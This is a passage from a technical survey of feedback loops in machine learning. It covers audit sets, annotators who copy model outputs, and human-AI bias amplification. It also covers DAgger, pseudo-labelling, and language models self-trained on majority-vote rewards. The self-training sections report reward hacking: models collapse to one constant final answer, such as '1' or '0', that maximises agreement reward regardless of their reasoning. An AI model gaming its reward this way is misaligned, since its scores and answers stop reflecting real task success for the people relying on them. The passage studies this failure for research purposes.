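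A dataset chosen for one model may also suit its successor badly. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) found that new models trained on actively chosen data did not consistently beat models trained on random samples. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in preference training of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, active selection gave little or no improvement over random selection and made each labelling and training cycle about 20 times slower. The exception was a harmlessness task on which some runs of the Gemma-2B model collapsed under random selection, which lowered the model's average benchmark accuracy by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. Active selection largely prevented this.

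### Language models trained on their own work

The same problem arises when a language model learns from its deployment logs. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night, each model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The experiment had 127 runs, each lasting between two weeks and a year.

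One judge was a separate model that accepted an attempt only if the user had clearly approved of the result. For two weeks, four of five runs with this judge performed nearly as well on shopping tasks as runs that learned from the true outcomes. They then declined, and by day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work. Almost all the accepted examples were still correct, but there were few of them. Kongsilp suggests that lessons covering some skills more than others may also narrow a model's abilities. Five runs are too few to separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of uneven coverage.

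On customer-service tasks, where customers could not see whether the agent had succeeded, 80% of the examples the judge accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. A change in the logs is not by itself evidence of a feedback loop, because users also change for reasons of their own. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that the requests people send to a deployed model shift considerably over time.

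### Exploration, weighting and audit sets

The standard remedy is to give every case some chance of being observed, then correct for the unequal chances. Suppose a fraud model scores refund claims, and the company learns whether a claim is fraudulent only by checking it. The company randomly checks half of the high-scoring claims and 5% of the low-scoring ones. It then weights each fraud it finds by 1 divided by the claim's chance of being checked, so a fraud found among the low-scoring claims counts as 20.

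| Score | Claims | Chance of a check | Claims checked | Frauds found | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Low | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,400 | 108 | | 360 |

Without weights, the fraud rate appears to be 108 out of 1,400, or 7.7%. The weighted estimate is 360 out of 10,000, or 3.6%. The weighted estimate is correct on average if the company knows each case's chance of being checked, so it needs to record that chance when it decides whether to check the case.

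When the company explores, it misses some fraud it could have caught. The 400 checks on low-scoring claims found 8 frauds, while 400 extra checks on high-scoring claims would have found about 40. In lending, exploration means granting some loans that the model predicts will not be repaid.

Weighting makes estimates noisier. The weighted fraud rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 1,400 checks spread evenly at random. The noise grows quickly as the chance of checking a claim shrinks. If the company checked only 0.5% of low-scoring claims, it would find no fraud among them 45% of the time, and each fraud it did find would add 2 percentage points to the estimate. If it never checked them, no weighting could account for the fraud it missed. Strict thresholds have this flaw, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that any fixed selection rule can be adapted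 by choosing cases at random a small fraction of the time.

Where exploration is unacceptable, Valdrighi and colleagues train the model for the worst case within known limits on the missing outcomes. The possible error in each retraining step grows with the share of rejected applicants and the width of those limits. In their lending simulation, this method performed nearly as well as training with every outcome visible, but it depends on credible limits.

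An audit set is a random sample of cases that the company keeps out of training and whose outcomes it checks regardless of what the model predicts. The company can use it, without weights, to estimate how the current model performs on the whole population. If it checked 500 of the 10,000 claims, it would expect to find 18 frauds and could estimate the fraud rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many checks. There is also about a 61% chance that the sample would contain no examples of a type of fraud that occurs in one claim in a thousand. A company with a particular question can choose its checks more efficiently. For example, *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to rank missing outcomes by how much checking each one would reduce uncertainty about severe losses, relative to the cost of the check. If predictions also change behaviour, the company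 needs a fresh audit after each new model, because the old sample reflects how people responded to the previous model.

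## When annotators use or follow a model

Human labels count as real data only if annotators make them independently of the model, just as an audit can expose a model's mistakes only if the people checking the cases judge them independently. Annotators can lose this independence by pasting in a model's answers, accepting its suggestions, or gradually adopting its biases. The dataset still records these labels as human, so the developer underestimates the synthetic fraction α.

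Suppose a model supplies half of a company's labels and people supply the rest, but the people copy 40% of theirs from the model. The true α is then 0.7, not 0.5. Copying also inflates the model's test scores. If the model matches independent human labels 70% of the time, and 40% of the test labels are copies of its own output, it appears to match 82% of the time.

### Annotators who paste in answers

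*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) was an early attempt to measure chatbot use among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Around June 2023, the researchers paid workers $1 for each summary of a medical abstract and collected 46 distinct summaries. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written for an older study, then applied it to the new batch. It flagged 21 summaries (46%) at a threshold of 50% probability and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. The researchers also logged keystrokes, and at the stricter threshold the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. With so few summaries, even the lower estimate has a margin of error from 20% to 45%, and summarising is an unusually easy task to hand to a chatbot.

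Newer measurements come mostly from surveys and vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people in mid-2025 about their views on drones and privacy. They suspected a participant of using a language model if the person copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted to using one. On Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, 8% of participants met these criteria, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

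Estimates of model use also depend on the criterion. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is closer to an upper limit on model use than an estimate of it, since people also copy and paste for other reasons.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked instead for AI agents that complete a whole survey. Their tests included typing rhythm and hidden instructions that only software would read. Failure rates ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a panel drawn from Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among people who took the survey in person. These tests can miss a person who uses a model only to improve some answers.

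None of these studies measured paid labelling for AI developers, where the evidence is thinner. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models were fired for using AI. The report relies on internal documents and anonymous contractors, one of whom admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, told Cox that it prohibits using language models and removes anyone it catches. Some contractors therefore do use AI, but nobody has published a rate. One of the documents instructs reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable.

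Answers pasted from a model can look better individually but make the dataset less varied. Xu and Malkin found that, on a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, suspected model answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for other answers, but were more similar to each other. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected model users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

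Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk appeared to reduce model use to above 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were then of very low quality, such as answering "yes" to an open-ended question.

### Suggestions that annotators accept

Many labelling systems show annotators a model's label and ask them to confirm or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main task was to label 200 quotes from conversations about vaccines and the pandemic in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each quote. Some annotators saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's labels as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, and some saw those labels already highlighted on the form.

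Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, but this rose to between 81% and 87% with suggestions. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted the labels in advance. Annotators reported more confidence but did not work faster, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

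The themes are open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were more accurate, but the model appeared more accurate when measured against them. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted annotators, and the same output scored 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. Unassisted annotators found four quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw the suggestions found 19.

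Having several people label each example offers little protection against the model's influence, because they all see the same suggestion. Suppose 60% of annotators would independently label an ambiguous customer message a complaint and 40% a question. The model suggests "question", and each annotator accepts the suggestion half the time and otherwise uses their own judgement. Each is now 70% likely to choose "question". The chance that a majority of five choose it rises from 32% to 84%, and adding more annotators would raise it further. Two annotators also agree 58% of the time instead of 52%, even though the suggestion was the less popular answer.

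Higher agreement among annotators who see a model's suggestions is poor evidence of better labels. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that people labelling video agreed more when they saw the same suggestions. Some of the increase may be useful, since people often mark the start and end of an event at slightly different moments for no good reason. But some may also come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. When annotators disagree because they hold different views, for example about whether a post is hateful, anchoring removes information that the developer may want.

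As a precaution, a project can show annotators the model's label only after they have recorded their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels speakers' attributes from text, did this and then had an expert review the cases where annotators and the model disagreed. This kept some of the benefit of using a model, which caught examples that annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence complaining that a dish did not look vegetarian. The model's label can't influence the judgement already recorded, but annotators see it before the next case, so it could influence later judgements.

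### What people learn from a biased model

Merely seeing those answers can change later judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, so answering "more sad" more or less than half the time indicates a bias.

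The first 50 people judged 53.1% of the sets as more sad. The researchers trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.3% of new sets as more sad. A new group of 50 then judged 300 sets. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Over six blocks of trials, the share of "more sad" in their initial answers rose from 50.7% to 61.4%. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they weren't simply copying it.

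In the comparison without a network, 50 people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. Another 50 people saw those judgements instead of the network's.

| Stage | With a neural network | People only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group, before seeing others' answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
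| New group, average while seeing others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The small change in the last group of the human chain was not statistically significant. That group had much less bias to learn from, so the comparison combines two effects: the network's stronger bias and people's willingness to follow a machine. Glickman and Sharot separated them by switching what they told people about the source of the answers. When they presented the network's answers as another person's, the share of "more sad" answers reached 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human answers as AI, it reached 54.6%. So both the answers and the belief that they came from AI contributed.

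The network amplified the bias because the human labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a small bias towards "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias without amplifying it. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it classified every set as more sad. If the pictures give no usable information about the label, always choosing the more common label gives the best accuracy.

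A good model can instead make people more accurate. In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they practised with an accurate algorithm, the average error of their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they absorbed only a small part of its error. People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about equal.

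These experiments cover one pass from people to a model and back to people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the last group's answers. They also leave open how long the learned bias lasts, which matters a great deal for a company that employs the same annotators for months.

### Copying the label mix or choosing the likeliest label

What happens over many rounds depends on how the model turns uncertainty into labels. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto study a growing dataset in which people label some new examples and the latest model labels the rest. Their example is a photo site where some users write their own tags and others accept automatic ones. (A later section covers models that train on their own labels with no human involved.)

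In the earlier example, 60% of annotators label the ambiguous messages complaints and 40% label them questions. If a model cannot tell these messages apart and always outputs the most likely label, it labels all of them complaints, so the 60/40 split becomes 100/0. If it instead draws labels at random in the proportions it learned, the split stays at 60/40, apart from chance variation.

The training data then follow the model's output. If α is 0.8, each new batch from the likeliest-label model contains 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 100% = 92% complaints, and the accumulated dataset approaches that figure. With no new human labels it approaches 100%, or reaches it in one round if each batch replaces the old data. Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because always answering "complaint" matches a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, while drawing labels at random in the annotators' 60/40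 proportions matches only 52%. A developer who selects models for accuracy will therefore choose the one that removes the annotators' disagreement from the data.

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias stays bounded if each model's labels are distributed nearly like its training labels. Suppose that the share of complaints in a model's output differs from the share in its training data by at most δ. Let B be the largest long-run gap between the model's output and human labels. As with a constant bias in synthetic examples, the training data pass on a fraction α of this gap. Training adds at most δ, so B ≤ αB + δ, or

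B ≤ δ / (1 − α).

If δ is one percentage point, the total bias cannot exceed 2 points at α = 0.5 or 5 points at α = 0.8. The model in the example that picks the most likely label starts with a gap of 40 points, so its bound at α = 0.8 is 200 points, which rules out nothing. The theorem also assumes that δ does not grow with the dataset and that the model's labels do not affect which examples arrive.

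The researchers tested the bound by running the loop on three tasks. An image classifier remained stable. Dogs made up half of its training images, and the share of images it classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels. A model that labelled people's roles in photographs was much less stable. In categories such as cooking, where about 70% of people had female labels, the first model labelled 90% of people female. After 16 rounds, the figure had risen to 97% at α = 0.8 and 95% at α = 0.5. In categories with a male majority, the bias toward male labels grew.

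The stable classifier also output the most likely label every time, which seems to contradict the theory. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with an earlier finding that a network trained until it fits every training label, including the inconsistent ones, tends to reproduce the label frequencies among inputs it can't distinguish. This is a conjecture supported by experiments, and it doesn't hold for every network. Glickman and Sharot's network, trained on random labels split 53/47, output the majority label every time, perhaps because they trained it with dropout, which discourages memorisation.

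In the third task, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences. The researchers counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds at α = 0.8, the average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Training the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, kept the final average at 0.8. But it also made the model much worse at predicting new text, raising its initial perplexity from 32 to 599.

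### When the model creates the situations and an expert labels them

In Taori and Hashimoto's loop, the inputs stay the same and the model affects the labels. The reverse can be very useful. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the model's actions determine which situations arise and an expert supplies the correct action for each.

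DAgger addresses a weakness of imitation learning, in which a model learns a task from recordings of an expert. An expert driver, for example, rarely drifts to the edge of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small mistake can then take the model into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more mistakes.

Suppose the task has T steps and the model errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in situations familiar from the recordings. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong, for a total of T − t + 1 mistakes. Adding over all possible steps gives

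ε [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε T(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the model can make about five mistakes on average, and doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples that number.

DAgger first trains a model on the expert's recordings. The model then performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The next round of training uses these examples and all the earlier ones. For the food-delivery assistant, staff would read conversations shaped by its own earlier replies and write what it should have said at each point.

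ε is now the model's error rate in the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is therefore Tε, or 0.1 in the example if ε is still one in a thousand.

Some mistakes cost more than others, so Ross and colleagues also bound the total cost. Imagine that the model performs the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Letting the model perform one more step changes the result only if it chooses a different action from the expert, which happens with probability ε on average. Let u be the most that such a mistake can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Handing over all T steps one by one then adds at most

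u T ε.

If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The two values of ε may also differ, because DAgger's model has to imitate the expert in a wider range of situations and may do so less accurately. The bound applies to the best model from any round, which may not be the last.

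Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A model trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve when given more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. In Super Mario Bros., a model trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The model trained with DAgger reached those positions itself, was given the correct actions for them and learned to get free.

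The Mario expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so its labels did not depend on the model's choice of action. A human expert who saw the model's chosen action first might anchor on it, as the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment did. The model could then keep making the same mistakes even in situations the expert had labelled.

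## Training on the model's own labels

In DAgger, an expert labels the situations the model gets into, but in self-training the model supplies the labels itself, so its mistakes go into the next training set along with its correct guesses. Training on these labels often improves the model for a while. How long the improvement lasts depends more on what the wrong labels have in common than on how many there are.

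### Pseudo-labels and confidence thresholds

Suppose staff at the food-delivery company have sorted 1,000 customer messages into complaints and questions, and another 20,000 messages remain unsorted. Pseudo-labelling with a confidence threshold uses both sets:

1. Train a classifier on the 1,000 labelled messages.
2. Run it on the 20,000 unlabelled messages and record the probability it gives to each label.
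3. Where the higher probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, treat that label as correct. Leave the other messages out for now.
4. Train the classifier on the true labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new classifier and replace the old pseudo-labels.

Lowering the threshold adds more labels but makes them less accurate overall. If 12,000 messages pass at 0.9 and 95% of their labels are correct, the training set gains 11,400 correct labels and 600 wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.6, perhaps 18,000 pass and 88% of their labels are correct, which means only 74% of the extra 6,000 labels are correct.

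A threshold also curates the training set by admitting only messages the classifier labels with high confidence, so hard messages become rarer. Wrong labels get through too if the classifier is confident in them. Training on a wrong label makes the classifier more confident in it, so the same message clears the threshold more easily in the next round. The number of accepted messages can therefore grow from round to round while their labels get no better.

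### Confirmation bias and its remedies

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call a network's overfitting to its own wrong labels "confirmation bias". They tested three remedies on image classifiers. They set no threshold, so they gave every unlabelled image a pseudo-label.

The first remedy is to use soft labels, which keep the model's probabilities instead of rounding them to a single answer. Suppose a classifier gives a 70% probability of "complaint" to a message that is really a question. Training adjusts each label's score in proportion to the target minus the predicted probability. A hard label sets the target for "complaint" at 100%, so the difference is 0.3 and training raises the probability of the wrong label. With a soft label, the target is 70%, so this example has no effect on the score until other examples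 change the prediction.

Arazo and colleagues updated the soft labels after every pass through the data. They also added two penalties. One discouraged the network from putting all the images in one class, on the assumption that the classes were equally common. The other pushed each prediction towards a single class, which made the labels less soft.

The second remedy, mixup, trains the network on blends of two examples. For a random weight δ between 0 and 1, the blended input and label are

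x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ and y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂.

A blend of 70% cat photo and 30% dog photo is labeled "70% cat, 30% dog". If one of the two pseudo-labels is wrong, the blended label is only partly wrong. Training on blended labels also discourages the network from making extreme predictions.

The third remedy sets a minimum number of true labels in each batch, the group of examples used for one update of the model. With 500 labelled photographs among the tens of thousands in CIFAR-10, a batch of 100 contains about one true label. Requiring 16 lowers α, the fraction of synthetic labels in each batch, from about 0.99 to 0.84, but the network then trains on the same 500 photographs more often. The table gives the share of validation images the network misclassified.

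| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Soft pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| Soft pseudo-labels, at least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Soft pseudo-labels, mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| All three remedies | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The minimum hardly mattered with 4,000 labels, because the network's first guesses were good enough, but with 500 labels the network needed all three. In another test, a network trained on 500 true labels alone misclassified 43.6% of images. That network had some extra training aids, so the comparison is rough, but soft pseudo-labels by themselves may have been no better than ignoring the unlabelled images.

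More true labels per batch did not always help. With 500 labels in total, requiring at least 64 in each batch raised the error from 13.7% to 19.4%, perhaps because the network began to memorise those few photographs. The network's design also mattered. A second type of network still misclassified 29.5% of photographs with all three remedies. Further randomisation during training reduced this to 10.9%.

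### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A language model can label its own answers by voting. It answers each question several times, the most common final answer counts as correct, and every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1. The others get 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more probable, and the updated model votes on the next questions. (Later sections cover rewards from a separate judge and from external checks.)

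Consider a question with two possible answers, which the model answers 15 times. If each attempt is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(15, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 15,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are right. At p = 60% this is about 79%, and at p = 40% it is about 21%. Voting makes the label more reliable on questions the model usually gets right and less reliable on the rest. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, provided that the wrong ones are scattered.

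The size of the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the average for that question. If nine of the 15 attempts give the same answer, the average reward is 0.6, so each of the nine is weighted by +0.4 and each of the other six by −0.6, whether or not the shared answer is correct.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate the effect of this training on a single question. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best solution in each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, a majority answer with a 60% probability would rise to 80% after one full round and 92% after two. Real training takes only a partial step each round. If the same answer remains the majority answer, the model eventually gives only that answer. He, Zuo and colleagues call this sharpening and derive similar results for rewards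 based on the model's confidence.

Suppose the right answer has a 60% probability on 70 questions and a 40% probability on 30 others, so the model starts with an average accuracy of 54%. If sharpening settles every question on the answer that was more probable at the start, accuracy rises to 70% and stays there. On this account, the loop can't beat the accuracy of the model's initial majority votes or fall far below it, but actual training runs have done both.

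### Early gains, then one answer to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Each step used 16 problems with 32 attempts at each. They trained separate copies on 12,000 problems from the standard MATH set, 919 older problems from the American competition AIME, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. They tested each copy on other competition problems and compared it with a copy trained on the true answers.

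On the first two collections, training on the vote worked about as well as training on the true answers. Accuracy on the test problems peaked at roughly double the starting model's for all three. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as quickly as with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with true answers. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

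After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, the model responded to the problems with a few incoherent tokens followed by the final answer "1". Its reward was near the maximum because all 32 attempts agreed. The reward measures only agreement, so a model can maximize it by always giving the same answer. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five rewards, including the majority vote and the model's average certainty about each token. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems and varied the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts. Nearly every setting ended in decline. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

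The form of the failure depended on the reward. Models trained with voting or average certainty as the reward declined most slowly. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy per token led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

The collapse can also leave the model's reasoning intact. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a time, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, its final answer to every question was 0. In two responses printed in the paper, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, but still answered 0 both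 times. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training did not favour answers that followed from the working.

### Which models last longer

How soon the decline begins depends heavily on the starting model. By step 40 in He and colleagues' comparison, the vote's rewards for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B almost never matched the rewards that true answers would give. A fine-tuned version of the same model improved first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by step 200, but more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout for a related model that had trained on worked solutions from a stronger model.

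He et al. turn this into a test of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning. They train each model on rewards from the vote until fewer than 1% of those rewards are correct, and count the steps. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach this point also gained more from training on true answers. With settings chosen to speed up the test, the models took between 14 and 195 steps, and the test used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would need. The paper describes the test as needing no true answers, but this seems to conflict with the test's definition, because counting correct rewards requires them.

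Rahman and colleagues also found that the success of majority voting depended on a model's earlier training. It worked for a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics, but failed or brought only temporary gains for the other models. Llama-3.2-3B could learn from the vote after fine-tuning on explicit step-by-step reasoning, and it gained most when it was trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not help.

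### Why small training sets are safer

He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the comparison with three random seeds, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did. In another test, training directly on 40 competition problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a separate set, without a later decline.

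One reason is that once all the attempts at a problem agree, each attempt's reward equals the average and the update is zero. With a set of 32 problems, the attempts soon agree on every problem and training stops changing the model. With a large set, training keeps reaching problems on which the attempts disagree, and a shortcut that works on all of them, such as a constant answer, keeps earning more reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own test on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where the model settled on one answer to nearly every problem but kept its accuracy.

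Small sets are therefore safe partly because learning stops, which also limits what the model can gain. But the model can improve even when the labels are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After the first 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, yet the model still improved on two sets of competition problems. The model must therefore learn something from a vote besides the winning answer.

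### How wrong votes can cancel

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains such gains by looking at a whole batch of questions instead of one question at a time. Each question contributes a vector of small changes to the same parameters, and training applies the sum of these vectors. In tests on Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own vector caused less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions' vectors caused nearly all of it.

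A wrong vote therefore has little influence on its own question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from the votes would still have made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. The effect of many wrong votes depends on whether their errors add up, which depends on error coherence, the degree to which errors on different examples push the model in the same direction.

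To see how errors add up, take B vectors with a typical length s, and let ρ be their average alignment. It is 0 if they point in unrelated directions and 1 if they are identical. The squared length of their sum is

B s² [1 + (B − 1)ρ].

The first part comes from each vector's own length and the second from the overlap between pairs. The sum grows as √B when ρ = 0, like a random walk, but eventually grows as B for any positive ρ.

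Wilson and colleagues compare the update from the votes with the one that true answers would give on the same responses. They split the difference into two parts. Shrinkage lies along the true-answer update and mostly acts like a smaller step. Misdirection lies at right angles to it and turns the update. Let R be the length of the misdirection divided by the length of the true-answer update, and let ε be the share of questions with a wrong vote. Applying the formula above to the εB errors and to the B true-answer vectors, then dividing, gives

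R² = ε (sₑ² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here sₑ and ρₑ are the typical length and alignment of the errors at right angles to the true-answer update, and s_g and ρ_g are those of the true-answer vectors. If ρₑ is zero, R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong. If ρₑ is positive, R can't fall below about ε(sₑ/s_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g), no matter how large the batch is.

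The table shows the angle between the two updates when 40% of votes are wrong, ρ_g is 0.02, the errors have the same length as the true-answer vectors, and there is no shrinkage.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors, ρₑ = 0 | Errors as aligned as the signal, ρₑ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29° | 30° |
| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 2,560 | 5° | 22° |

In a small batch, the two kinds of error are almost equally harmful. Only a large batch separates them.

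### Measuring the errors

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment of the true-answer vectors was about 0.022 for questions with a correct majority and 0.007 for the rest. The errors' alignment was 0.0004 or less, about the same as that of vectors from random rewards. This is plausible because the wrong answer to one problem is usually unrelated to the wrong answer to the next, while sound reasoning habits help with many problems.

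Wilson and colleagues then measured the direction of the updates on five Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. Even two true-answer updates don't match perfectly if they come from different sets of questions, because each set has its own peculiarities. After correcting for this noise, they found that the cosine of the angle between the vote's update and the true-answer update was 1, within the margin of error, on every model. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite directions.

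Their clearest test kept the number of errors fixed and changed only their pattern. They took the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses to 636 questions and flipped some of them. One version flipped rewards at random, and the other flipped those of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives each version's corrected cosine with the true-answer update.

| Share of rewards flipped, approximately | Random flips | Flips by length |
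|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The corrected estimate can slightly exceed 1 by chance, and the updates in the 30% random test were too noisy for a confidence interval, but theory predicts the same result. If each reward flips with probability ε, a correct response receives an average reward of 1 − ε and an incorrect one receives ε. The difference falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε, so 30% random flips reduce the expected update to 40% of its size without changing its direction. Flipping by length instead removes the reward from long correct responses and gives it to short incorrect ones. These errors all favour short responses over long ones, whatever the question, and at 30% that preference outweighs the signal about correctness.

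These tests measure single updates. Rahman and colleagues tested whole training runs by replacing the true answers to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models began to decline when 50% were wrong. Some models can therefore still improve with a high error rate, even when the errors are those a vote would tend to pick.

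### What the batch result leaves open

Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions, 256 at a time, using true answers as labels for one and the model's majority votes for the other. Training on votes did more than sharpen the model's existing answers. Of 66 hard test problems on which the starting model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, about three times as many as expected from resampling alone. The model had not trained on those problems, so the improvement came from training on other questions.

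Training on true answers still produced a better model than training on the vote. On 500 test problems, training on the vote raised single-response accuracy by about 90% as much as training on true answers did, but it raised the accuracy of a 64-response majority by only about a quarter as much. Doubling the batch did not close the gap, which suggests that misdirection within each batch did not cause it.

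The paper lists several limitations. It trained only one model, from a family known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Each reward had two runs of 26 steps, and the paper does not analyse the sharp rise in entropy that began after step 15 of the voting run. It also measured raw updates, whereas the optimiser used in training rescales the changes to different parameters. Most importantly, two runs can have nearly the same update at each step and still diverge.

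Their own data show the beginning of such a drift. Over nine steps, errors from different steps had an average alignment of 0.03, which is small but clearly above that of random rewards. By the formula for adding vectors, this makes the total error after nine steps only 11% larger than if the errors were unrelated. After 500 steps, it would be four times as large as with unrelated errors if the alignment and the size of the errors stayed constant, which nobody has checked.

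### From unrelated errors to a shared one

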